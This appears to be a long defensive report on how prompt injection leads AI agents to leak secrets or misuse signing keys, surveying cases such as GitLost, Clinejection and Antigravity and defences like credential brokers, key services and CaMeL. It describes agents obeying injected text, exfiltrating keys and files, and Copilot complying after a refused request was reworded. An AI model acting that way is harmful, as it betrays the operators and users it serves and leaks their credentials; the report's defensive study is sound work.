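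In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories, using the configurations the vendors ship. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Anthropic's system disclosed secrets in several rounds of testing. Anthropic paid for each report and fixed each flaw, and Meged used each fix to work out where to look next. He did not consider the fixes careless, since each one closed the hole he had reported. In the last round, he recovered secrets with no connection to an outside server, no written file and no log entry.

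In Google's case, the agent ignored a restriction the operator had set, even though Meged had used the configuration Google recommends for untrusted text. The resulting advisory has the maximum severity score, 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave files that a later stage treated as trustworthy. Help Net Security does not report that Codex disclosed a secret.

A model without tools can also cause a leak if the surrounding program mishandles its output. GitHub offered a ready-made workflow that asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) explains that the workflow inserted the summary directly into a command. An attacker who could influence the summary could therefore run commands on the machine that posted it.

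This is the GitHub case most like the licence company's form, because the model only had to summarise a stranger's message. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the workflow to pass the summary separately from the command, much as database developers fixed SQL injection. The fix prevents the summary from becoming part of the command, but an injection can still change the summary's content. Google also corrected a workflow in which text from an issue could influence the model's output and, through it, a later step with more privileges.

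*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 112,568 GitHub workflows and found that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of them, or 3.7 per cent. The share is presumably higher among workflows that use a language model, since many of those examined do not. The researchers ran copies of the workflows with fake secrets, so the total counts possible thefts rather than actual ones. The 4,174 workflows relied on only 15 widely used components, so repairing one component could protect many projects.

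Fendley and colleagues describe nine of the affected GitHub workflows in detail. All nine could leak credentials, although six had warnings in the prompt and three of those six also had restrictions in the code. By publication, three of the reports had earned a bounty, four had received an acknowledgement, and two had no recorded response. The researchers also examined 9,154 templates for n8n, a tool for automating office work that can process forms and emails, and found only eight that an attacker could hijack.

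In its GitLost demonstration, published in July 2026, Noma extracted whole documents. A workflow on a public repository used Copilot to handle issues and had permission to read the organisation's private repositories. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. Copilot had refused the instruction when it appeared alone, but complied when Noma reworded it to look like part of the existing task.

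Noma used its own repositories and told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. GitHub already advised giving such agents few permissions and keeping secrets away from them. The leaked file was only an introduction to the project, but if a developer had saved a signing key in the private repository, the agent could have published it the same way.

Clinejection, from February 2026, led to a real attack. Cline is a coding assistant whose developers used Claude to sort new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in an issue's title could redirect the model. An attacker could then use a cache shared by several workflows to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week after Khan publicly described the flaw, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent on users' computers. Khan said another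 person had found his test and used it against Cline. The developers withdrew the release and revoked the token.

An attacker can use a stolen publishing token, like a stolen signing key, to make software appear to come from the real developer, but Cline's developers could stop further misuse of their token by revoking it.

### Private keys and forged logins

In August 2026, the security company Straiker demonstrated the theft of private keys in *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026). Padilla Soqui connected Google's coding assistant Antigravity to an email inbox, and the user asked it to check recent emails and deal with them. One email was written to look like a request for a company backup. Antigravity searched the computer for SSH keys and for PEM files, a common format for private keys and certificates, and uploaded what it found to the attacker's server.

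The assistant could read the keys because the user had access to them. Padilla Soqui notes that an attacker might use the keys to log in to other machines or to sign documents in the organisation's name. Of the demonstrations described here, this is the closest to the theft of a signing key through submitted text. The main differences are that the text arrived by email and a person had to approve the program before it ran.

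When the assistant ran its commands directly, Antigravity's approval prompt displayed the files and the destination, and warned that the request looked unsafe. When the assistant put the commands in a script, the prompt displayed only the script's name and location. Antigravity was asking for permission to run a program without showing what the program did. Padilla Soqui's evidence supports this explanation, which is simpler than his own conclusion that the assistant had persuaded its user that nothing was wrong. The assistant's summary gave the correct destination, but only after the upload.

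Straiker reported the flaw to Google on 13 July. Google classified the report as a duplicate of an earlier one on 31 July and acknowledged Straiker's report on 7 August. Straiker's account does not mention a fix. Straiker sells tools for securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, although the screenshots document the main steps.

AppSec Labs' *Prompt Injection to Account Takeover* describes a breach involving both prompt injection and a signing key. A company used a language model to handle customer requests, and the model's prompt included session data and an internal web address. A message in the customer chat made the system redirect a request to the attacker's server. The request carried a login token signed with HMAC, which uses a shared secret. The attacker then forged an administrator token and gained full access.

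The injection did not reveal the signing key. According to AppSec Labs, the key was weak and had already leaked to the client, the part of the application that runs on the customer's device. The stolen token showed the attacker which scheme the company used and what a valid token looked like. Even without the earlier leak, the attacker could have used the token to find a weak key by testing guesses on their own computer until one produced the right signature.

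AppSec Labs recommends keeping secrets and cookies away from the model, blocking requests to unauthorised addresses, and using a signature scheme with separate private and public keys. It names neither the company nor the news report its account is based on, so nobody can check the account independently. The account illustrates how two separate mistakes can combine, but it does not confirm that a theft took place.

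### The dispute over fault

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether such leaks are the fault of the model, the software around it, or the person who configured it. Meged blames the surrounding software, and told Help Net Security that in his tests "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". One part of the software approved a command because it only read data, and another published the output because that was the default. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but the combination disclosed a secret. Guan similarly blames designs that keep powerful tools and secrets in the same place as untrusted text.

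The clearest evidence comes from *GitInject* (2026), which tested the same pull-request text on workflows for three products. The Codex workflow leaked a GitHub token because an earlier step had saved the token in a file that the agent could read. The Gemini workflow had a setting that prevented the step from saving the token, so no wording of the attack could have extracted it from that file. The attack also failed on the Claude workflow, though a different wording might succeed there.

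That result points to configuration as the cause, as vendors often argue. Slack and ServiceNow called the behaviour intended, and Anthropic said its review tool was not built to withstand injection. The argument is reasonable for GitLost, where the operator had given a public-facing agent access to private repositories against GitHub's advice. It is much weaker where the operator used the vendor's defaults, as in most of Meged's tests, or followed its recommendations, as in his test of Gemini, because few customers can be expected to find a flaw that the vendor's own security staff missed.

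The model still affects how hard an attack is. Copilot refused Noma's first attempt, and Microsoft had to disguise its request to Claude. These refusals probably stop many careless attackers, but in both cases the researchers got past them by changing the wording, and the access that made the leak possible was still there.

Payments for reports can obscure this difference. Meged argues that when a company pays for each bypass separately, it treats each one as closed even if they all come from the same design. The amounts are also a poor guide to severity, since Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw that it rated 9.4. Operators can learn more by checking whether the fix removed the secret, removed the channel, or only blocked the route the researcher used.

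*GitInject* also describes an issue that led Cline to list a project's private repositories, and recommends letting only the project's members trigger the agent. That fix works for a programmer's assistant but not for a feedback form, which exists to receive messages from strangers. The form's operator has to limit what the model can access instead.

The licence company could not blame a vendor for the leak, because no vendor's patch would remove the key from the company's prompt. In the table below, "demonstration" includes tests on vendors' own systems.

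| Case | Entry point | Secret or data exposed | Output channel | Status | Response or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase, 2025 | Support ticket | Integration tokens | Reply in the ticket | Demonstration | Read-only mode; advice to avoid production data |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Chat message | API key | Link that the user clicks | Demonstration | Rejected at first, then patched |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Web form | Customers' email addresses | Image address | Demonstration | Trusted addresses enforced; domain secured |
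| ServiceNow | Support ticket | Data from another ticket | Email | Demonstration | "As designed"; documentation updated |
| Claude Code Security Review, 2026 | Pull-request title | API key and GitHub token | Public comment or log | Demonstration | One command blocked |
| Gemini CLI Action, 2026 | Issue and comments | API key | Public comment | Demonstration | More warnings in the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot agent, 2026 | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials | Pull request | Demonstration | Called a known limitation |
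| Claude Code Action, Microsoft's test, 2026 | Issue text | API key | Comment, log or web request | Demonstration | File tool restricted |
| Claude Code Action, Novee's tests, 2026 | Pull request | Workflow secrets | Several, including one without logs | Demonstration | Repeated patches |
| GitLost, 2026 | Issue | Private file | Public comment | Demonstration | Existing guidance advised fewer permissions |
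| Clinejection, 2026 | Issue title | Publishing credentials | Shared workflow cache | Real theft | Release withdrawn; token revoked |
| Antigravity, 2026 | Email | SSH and PEM private keys | Upload to a server | Demonstration | Classified as a duplicate; no fix recorded |
| AppSec Labs' account, 2025 | Customer chat | Login token; signing key leaked separately | Request to a server | Reported breach, victim unnamed | Separate public and private keys advised |

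## Keeping the key where the model cannot read it

The licence company can fix its mistake without making its model better at resisting injections, because the problem is where the key is kept. How far the company has to move the key depends on whether the analysis step ever needs anything signed. A ticket from a customer who has lost their licence file is a good test of each option, because resolving it requires a signature.

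### Taking the key out of the prompt

The easiest fix is to stop sending the key to the model. The automatic reply needs only the version number and the download address, so the code that builds the prompt can copy those two values by name and ignore the rest of the configuration. OWASP recommends moving credentials into systems that the model does not directly access.

When the lost-licence ticket arrives, the code loads the two values, adds the ticket and perhaps a help page, and sends the result to the model, which drafts a reply. The key stays in the configuration file, which the licence service opens when it makes the replacement licence.

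Even after the key is removed from the prompt, a model with tools that open files may still be able to read it. The licence company's model has no tools, so it cannot then read the key unless a retrieved page, an attached log line or something else puts it back in the prompt. The company can catch some of these accidents by scanning the finished prompt before sending it, using the same public-key test as for replies.

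Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and suggests copying only the files the agent needs.

### A separate identity for the analysis step

The next option is to run the analysis step under an account without permission to read the key. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of identity standards for AI agents, reports that standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads (programs with their own identities) rather than as users.

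Suppose the company has added a log-reading tool, and an injection in the lost-licence ticket gets the model to request the configuration file. The operating system refuses to open the file for that account, and the model receives only an error message.

The model then cannot read the key, provided that the account has no other way to get it. GitHub's Copilot agent did not meet this condition. GitHub had removed secrets from the agent's commands, but other programs on the same machine still held them. An agent's identity can also give it access to the key. *AI Identity* describes a feature of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, that lets an agent exchange its workload identity for permission to retrieve secrets. The agent no longer needs a stored password, but the key is readable again if the agent retrieves it this way.

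An operator whose analysis step only sorts and summarises tickets does not need to add a broker or key service. These tools protect secrets while leaving them usable, for systems that have to act on a ticket. Connecting a ticket-sorting model to one would give it access it does not need.

### Credential brokers

A *credential broker* is a trusted component that adds a credential to an outgoing request, so the model and its tools never hold it. At the licence company, a broker would protect the API key that the analysis step uses to call the licence service, but it would not sign licences.

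Many systems still give the agent the secret itself. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 53 per cent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker that runs beside each agent in a healthcare system. If the licence company used one, the model would respond to the lost-licence ticket by calling a "reissue" tool, which would send a request without a credential to the broker's local address. The broker would check the request's destination and size, add the API key, forward the request to the licence service, and return the response. An attacker who hijacked the model could still send requests through the broker but could not copy the API key.

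Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the same arrangement for Claude Code on the web, where Git credentials and signing keys stay outside the agent's sandbox and a proxy handles all Git operations.

A broker can restrict more than a request's destination. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that requires the agent to register a session and then ask for permission to do one narrow thing, such as sending a particular type of request to a single address. The broker checks this against its policy and returns a handle that works only in that session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request again, including the structure of its contents, before adding the secret and sending the request. It then removes any credentials from the response and records the transaction in a log that reveals tampering.

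Jin and colleagues told agents to reveal an API key. The two systems that gave the agent the key directly leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. The researchers also tested whether an agent would use a credential for something outside its permission. No agent did in any of the systems, including the two without a broker, so that test provides no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions prevent misuse.

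Brokers have practical gaps as well. According to Anthropic's guide, a proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic before it can add a credential, and some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly. The broker is also worth attacking because, as Ganesan notes, the secrets inside are still ordinary passwords that work for anyone who copies them.

### Two experiments on a commercial vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker that their employer sells. A broker can eliminate the first two stages of their five-stage chain, in which a secret enters the system and the system copies it. It does not by itself address the last two, in which an attacker uses the credential's privileges and the credential keeps working elsewhere.

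The vault stores each credential in a *connector*, a record that also names the one service that may receive it. Code written by the agent can read only the connector's name. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments in September 2026, one with a connector for FRED, an economic database, and one with a connector for GitHub. In each, code inside the agent's sandbox searched for the credential in environment variables, the files that usually hold credentials, and its own outgoing requests. It also contacted echo services, websites that send back whatever request they receive, to test whether the vault attached the credential to requests for the wrong destination.

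All 16 probes had the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded although the code that made it held no credential. The searches found nothing, the echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no credential. Attempts to reach the internal addresses that issue temporary cloud credentials timed out.

The FRED connector did not work, however, because FRED expects its key in the web address and somebody had configured the vault to send it in a header. No secret leaked, and Kenney and colleagues present the failure as a reminder that storing credentials centrally does not ensure they are configured correctly. The failure also weakens the first experiment. Without a successful authenticated request, there is no evidence that the vault attached the FRED credential to any request, so the credential's absence from the echo services proves little.

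Kenney and colleagues then scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, because an injection can still change what the agent does. The score for connectors with too many privileges fell from 20 to 15, because the vault does not limit what a credential permits.

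These scores are judgements on an ordinal scale, so a score of 12 does not mean about half the risk of a score of 25. The vendor's own employees made these judgements. There were only sixteen probes, and none was an injection. Kenney and colleagues say that running an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step. The experiments give fair evidence that this vault hid one working credential from the code in its sandbox, but they don't show how often an attacker could misuse it.

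### Key services

A *key service* is a hardware module or cloud service that signs data on request and never releases the private key. AWS KMS, Amazon's key service, creates the private key internally, and the key never leaves the service unencrypted.

A broker cannot protect the key quite as well as a hardware module can. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that a software vault puts the raw key in a computer's memory when it uses it, so an intruder who can read that memory can copy the key. A hardware module computes the signature internally and returns only the signature.

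If the licence service used AWS KMS, the replacement licence would take five steps, following the reference page for the request, AWS's *Sign*:

1. The licence service finds the purchase and writes the licence, with the customer's name, the edition and the expiry date.
2. It sends AWS the licence, the identifier of the key and the name of the signature scheme.
3. AWS checks that the caller has permission to sign with that key.
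4. AWS signs the licence and returns the signature.
5. The licence service attaches the signature and emails the file.

AWS supports Ed25519, so the company could keep its licence format. It would still need a new key, because copies of the old one remain in prompts and logs. Importing the old key into hardware would not remove those copies.

Anything that can make the request in step 2 can now use the key. AWS documents checks on the caller's permission, the state of the key and the form of the request, but not on whether anybody bought the licence. It accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes. For anything larger, the caller sends a *digest*, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original, so AWS does not receive the content. Whoever operates the signing service therefore has to check the content before the request reaches AWS.

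An attacker can also steal the credential that the licence server uses to request signatures, and then use it from their own computer until the company revokes it. The intruders in the Dragos experiment tested stolen AWS credentials within hours.

### Short-lived keys and identity-based signing

A company can also avoid keeping a long-lived private key that could be stolen. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, replaces the stored key with proof of the signer's identity. Suppose the licence company uses it to sign a new release of its program. The signing tool creates a key pair in memory and obtains an identity token, a statement from a provider such as Google or GitHub that the signer controls a certain account. If an automated build signs the release, the token can identify the workflow instead, according to Sigstore. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and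 issues a short-lived certificate that connects the identity to the new public key. The tool signs the release, records the signature and the time in a public log, and destroys the private key.

Anyone who downloads the release can check that the expected identity signed it while the certificate was valid. An attacker who broke into the company a week later would find no key.

The weak point is now the identity, because an attacker who can obtain the right token can sign as the company. Sigstore's signing tool can take the token from an environment variable, and on a Google cloud server it automatically uses the server's own identity. If the model's tools can run commands where that variable is set or on such a server, an injection could cause them to sign something as the company, even though the company has no permanent key.

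Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that an attacker who compromises an identity may obtain unauthorised certificates. It requires verifiers to reject certificates that are missing from the public log, so the identity's owner can find any forgery there. But Sigstore does not monitor the log for its users, and if nobody else does, the misuse may go unnoticed.

*Trusted publishing* applies a similar idea to package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. The registry accepts short-lived proof of identity from a project's build system instead of a stored publishing token. Ganesan describes a worm that spread in 2025 and 2026 by stealing stored tokens, which were long-lived and worked from any machine, and using them to publish itself in the victims' packages. Trusted publishing leaves no stored token to steal, but an attacker who can change what the build system publishes,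 as in the Cline case, can still publish under the project's name.

Neither system suits the company's licences well, because the desktop program checks them offline against one built-in public key and would have to be changed to check certificates and signing times instead. Using a key service for licences would be a smaller change.

### The confused deputy

Brokers, key services and identity-based signing all keep a long-lived key away from the model, but none of them prevents signing misuse if the model can trigger a signature. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the general problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

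Tymshare's staff gave its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

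Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not keep them apart. He argues that the code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The same thing happens when a developer adds a "sign" tool to a model that previously only summarised tickets. The summarising has not changed, but the customer's text can now influence how the model uses the company's authority.

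*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which an agent uses a resource for a user when the agent is permitted to use that resource but the user is not. At the licence company, the submitter has no right to an enterprise licence but the licence service can make one, so a model with the wrong tool would let the submitter get one from the service.

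Ordinary security checks do not detect this. *AI Identity* observes that OAuth confirms that an agent's token is valid and covers the action, which is true even when an attacker has chosen the target. Verifying signatures on instructions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a system that acted only on instructions with a valid HMAC tag blocked every unsigned or forged instruction. But it still accepts text that an attacker wrote if a legitimate component tags it.

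Sambrook and Sovio measured signing misuse by letting agents sign files with a key they could not read, using a software emulator in place of the hardware. They placed injections in the material the agents processed. They chose three models that tend to follow injections and left out a fourth that followed only one in 48. With no further checks, the attacker got a signature on the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials. In a separate set-up that kept the private key in an ordinary file, the attacker obtained it in 8 of 36 trials. Moving the key into the keystore stopped the theft completely but did not stop agents from signing the wrong document.

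Misuse of the signing service is still easier to contain than theft of the key, because the operator can log misuse and end it by withdrawing access, whereas a stolen key works until every program that verifies signatures rejects it. In both cases, forged licences still work after the attack ends, because withdrawing access does not invalidate a signature. After misuse, the company can use its list of what the service signed to block the forgeries one by one. It has no such list after a theft, so it has to stop accepting the key altogether. Expiry dates limit the damage from forgeries that nobody finds. AWS recommends limiting how long any signature is effective, and notes that its signatures contain no date, so the signer has to put one in the message.

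### What the signing service should check

The most useful control is a signing service that performs specific actions instead of signing whatever it receives. Jin and colleagues rejected a reusable signing interface for SSH logins because the necessary limits are hard to enforce across requests, so their broker runs the whole command itself. The licence company's equivalent is a service that accepts the request "reissue the licence for this purchase" and writes the licence from its own records. It never accepts a finished licence from the model.

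Hardy proposed a similar solution called *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who wanted debugging output would have given the compiler a capability for a file the user could write to, and a file name alone would not have let the compiler open the billing records. Similarly, the code around the model could attach each ticket to the account of the logged-in customer who sent it, and give the model a tool that reissues only that customer's licence. The tool would take no name or edition from the model, so an injection could not change either.

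A service that signs data prepared by another program needs rules for what it will sign. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing only if checks of authorisation, structure, freshness, field consistency and format all succeed. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) considers keys that can sign only messages that satisfy a stated rule. The mathematics can enforce such a rule perfectly even when the rule is too loose. If a rule is meant to cover one project's software but checks only that the file's name begins with the project's name, the key can also sign unrelated files whose names begin that way. Similarly, a rule that accepts any well-formed licence would accept an enterprise licence that nobody bought.

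Sambrook and Sovio's strongest control applies when the operator knows in advance what it wants signed. Before the agent reads anything, the operator records a hash of the approved document, and the signing service rejects any document that doesn't match. No attack got past this check, which is expected given its design. The control suits software releases, where a person can approve a finished build, but not requests about lost licences, because nobody knows in advance which customers will write.

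For documents that nobody could approve in advance, Sambrook and Sovio sent each request to a person. The attacks' success rate fell to zero, from 87 per cent on one model and 100 per cent on another. However, nobody answered the requests during the attacks, so they all timed out. In the tests with legitimate requests, a script approved them. The experiment shows that the forgeries would have reached a person, but it did not test whether the person would have noticed them. Sambrook and Sovio warn that staff who receive too many requests start approving them without looking, and their prototype does not limit the number.

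They also tried having a language model judge whether each signature matched the user's original request. It blocked substitute documents with unrelated names but never one with a plausible name. They keep it only to reduce the number of requests that reach people.

An approval is safer if it covers one exact action. In Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, the approver receives a summary on their own device and signs a hash of the exact request, so an attacker cannot reuse the approval for something else. Antigravity's prompt was much less specific, displaying only the name of a script.

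Using separate keys limits the damage from any single mistake. If the licence company signs licences and software updates with different keys, someone who misuses the licence service can get free licences but cannot sign malicious updates. Sambrook and Sovio add that staff and agents should not share a key, because staff tools may connect to the hardware directly and bypass the checks meant for the agent. Capping the number of signatures also limits the damage. Sambrook and Sovio's tests allowed 15 per session, which would limit the number of forgeries but not prevent the first.

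### The licence company's new flow

The company can send every customer who has lost a licence to a web page that handles the request without a language model, so its model does not need to request signatures.

| Stage | Old flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|
| Building the prompt | Code pastes in the whole configuration, including the key | Code copies in the version number and download address |
| Running the model | The analysis step can obtain everything in the service's configuration | The analysis step has its own account, which cannot open the configuration |
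| Replying | The model writes the whole reply | The model writes the reply, and code adds a fixed link to the reissue page |
| Making a new licence | The service signs with the key from its configuration | A separate licence service checks the purchase and has a key service sign the licence |
| Delivering it | By email | By email, only to the address recorded with the purchase |

In the new flow, the customer who lost their licence follows the link and enters their order number. The licence service finds the purchase, writes the same licence as before and has it signed. If an attacker enters somebody else's order number, that person receives another copy of their own licence. A limit of one copy per day would contain this nuisance.

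The model cannot reach the new key. An injection can still distort a label or put something misleading in the reply, so the analysis step needs its own restrictions to deal with that. If the company later lets the model start the reissue itself, the model will be able to trigger use of the key, and the checks in the licence service will become the main protection.

### Cost, delay and misconfiguration

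The delay is too small to matter for the licence company's 200 support tickets a day. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a signature with the fixed checks took about 10 milliseconds with the software emulator and 350 milliseconds with a real security chip. Adding the judge model raised these times to about 1.1 and 1.4 seconds and limited the system to less than one signature per second. That is too slow for a service that signs a login token for every visitor, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude such uses.

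Most of the expense is staff time, because somebody has to separate the accounts, write the rules, and change programs designed to hold a key. Jin and colleagues concede that existing SSH workflows would need adapting. The company also depends on AWS and could not issue licences during an outage there. Licences already on customers' computers would keep working, because the program checks them offline.

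Misconfiguration is harder to notice when it gives too much access than when it gives too little. Corvic's FRED connector failed on its first request, so anyone using it would have found the error at once. If the company mistakenly gave the analysis step permission to sign, ordinary tickets would still be processed normally. The operator therefore has to test requests that should fail. Using the analysis step's own account, the operator can try to open the configuration file, reach the cloud server's internal credential address and request a signature. AWS offers a "dry run" option that reports whether the signing request would succeed.

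## Restricting what the analysis step can do

The licence company's model can no longer reach the signing key, but it still writes to strangers in the company's name, and a help page or log line could accidentally bring another secret into its context. Training the model to resist injections reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study of 12 published defences in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, and human testers defeated all 12. The safer approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit what the hijacked model can do.

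### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one system. With all three, an attacker's text can get the model to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The licence company's original form had all three, even though its model had no tools, because the key was in the prompt, the ticket came from a stranger, and the reply went back to that stranger.

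Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader version. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or issuing a licence. An agent that needs all three properties must not act on its own. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent may also switch properties during a session. For example, it can browse the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

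The trifecta is too loose for signing misuse because it covers only data theft. An attacker who tricks a model into issuing an enterprise licence has stolen no data. Willison welcomed Meta's rule for covering such actions, but soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and state changes as safe, even though a model without access to private data can still do harm. At the licence company, for example, an attacker could trick a model that can only close tickets into closing every complaint.

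Meta's rule also depends on how the operator classifies things. An operator who sees a signing service only as a tool that changes state, and not as a sensitive system, would conclude that the rule permits a model to read tickets and request signatures. There is a similar gap between sessions. If one session summarises tickets and another, with access to the licence service, acts on the summaries, each appears to satisfy the rule, but the summaries can carry an attacker's instructions from one to the other. To close this gap, the operator has to treat anything derived from a ticket as untrusted.

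In other cases both rules are too strict. If the company's automatic reply mentions which edition the customer owns, the system combines private data, untrusted text and an outward channel, yet the customer learns only what they already know. Neither rule distinguishes between a label with five possible values and a free-text email. Taken literally, Meta's rule would require someone to approve 200 replies a day, and Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly. Both rules are good for finding dangerous combinations quickly, but the operator then has to check which data could leave and through which channel.

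### A reader without secrets or tools

A *reader model* processes untrusted text but has no access to secrets or tools. The surrounding code sends it the operator's instructions and one ticket, and gets text back. If an injection takes over the reader completely, the attacker controls only that text, so the damage depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

The code should therefore accept only a fixed format. Many model services offer *constrained decoding*, which stops the model from producing any token that would break a given format. For the licence company, the format could require a label from the list of five and a whole number from 1 to 10. Ordinary code should check the result again, in case somebody later changes the model or switches the feature off.

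A fixed format restricts each field only as much as the field's type does. A summary field that accepts any string can contain a key, a web address or new instructions, and the record will still pass the check.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes using these types in security policies. In one example, an assistant has to create a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. A reader processes the emails and answers yes or no. A policy can let that answer decide whether the assistant creates the event, because the untrusted emails then influence the plan by only one bit. The same policy would reject a free-text answer. This is safe only if both answers are acceptable. If "yes" caused the licence service to issue a licence, an attacker could get one by manipulating that answer.

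### A planner that never receives the ticket

Some tasks require a model to choose the actions as well as process the text. In 2023 Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, which gives the choice of actions to a separate model, the *planner*, that never receives the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named employee. In a typical version of the pattern, the work goes as follows:

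1. The planner receives the user's request and asks for the notes.
2. The surrounding code fetches the notes, stores them in a variable, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of that variable. A reader writes the summary, and the code stores it in another variable.
4. The planner asks for an email to the named employee containing the summary. The code inserts the text and sends the email.

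An injection in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a recipient or an extra step, because the planner never processes it.

The pattern does not protect the data itself. If the user had asked the assistant to email whoever wrote the notes, the reader would have had to extract the address from the notes, and an injection could have supplied a different one. The planner would then have emailed the wrong person, even though sending an email was the correct action.

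The pattern also requires the request to the planner to come from someone trustworthy, which the submitter of a feedback form is not. A developer who passes each ticket to the planner as "the user's request" lets an attacker control the planner. The request has to come from the operator, who wants the same thing done with every ticket, so the licence company doesn't need a planning model. A developer can write the plan once, as ordinary code that calls the reader, checks the fields and chooses a reply.

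### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the dual LLM pattern to protect the data as well. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planner writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs the operator's *policies*, small functions that inspect the tags and allow or refuse the call. For example, a policy can refuse to send an email if the recipient is not permitted to read something in it.

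Anything computed from a tagged value inherits its tags. So a key tagged as readable only by the licence service would stay blocked even if it were encoded in a way that an output scanner would miss. This works only if the key enters the system as a tagged value. If a developer pastes it into the operator's instructions, the interpreter has no tag to track.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the planner decide what to do one step at a time. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. FIDES puts untrusted results in variables, so the planner can pass them on without processing them. The planner can open a variable to see its contents, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policies block actions that could do harm. The planner can also send a reader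 a narrow question about the variable, as in the calendar example.

The Microsoft researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and a set of injection attacks. They used GPT-4o and compared FIDES with an ordinary planner, with and without policy checks. The counts of successful attacks below leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the completion rates weight the four kinds of task equally.

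| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary planner, policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both planners, so the security comes from the checks. They also reduce the number of tasks completed, and FIDES's variables recover some of that loss, raising completion from 42 to 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's advantage grew to 16 points. FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than an ordinary planner, but that comparison had the policy checks switched off, so it does not show how many fewer tasks the secure version completes.

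The zeros also depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their labels matched the attacks they were about to run. The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator has to choose labels without knowing the attacks. A feedback service can choose labels more easily than most systems, because it can label everything the submitter wrote as untrusted.

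Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, report recent figures for five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it had any data. If a search result showed that another step was necessary, an ordinary agent could add it, but CaMeL could only follow the branches already in its program.

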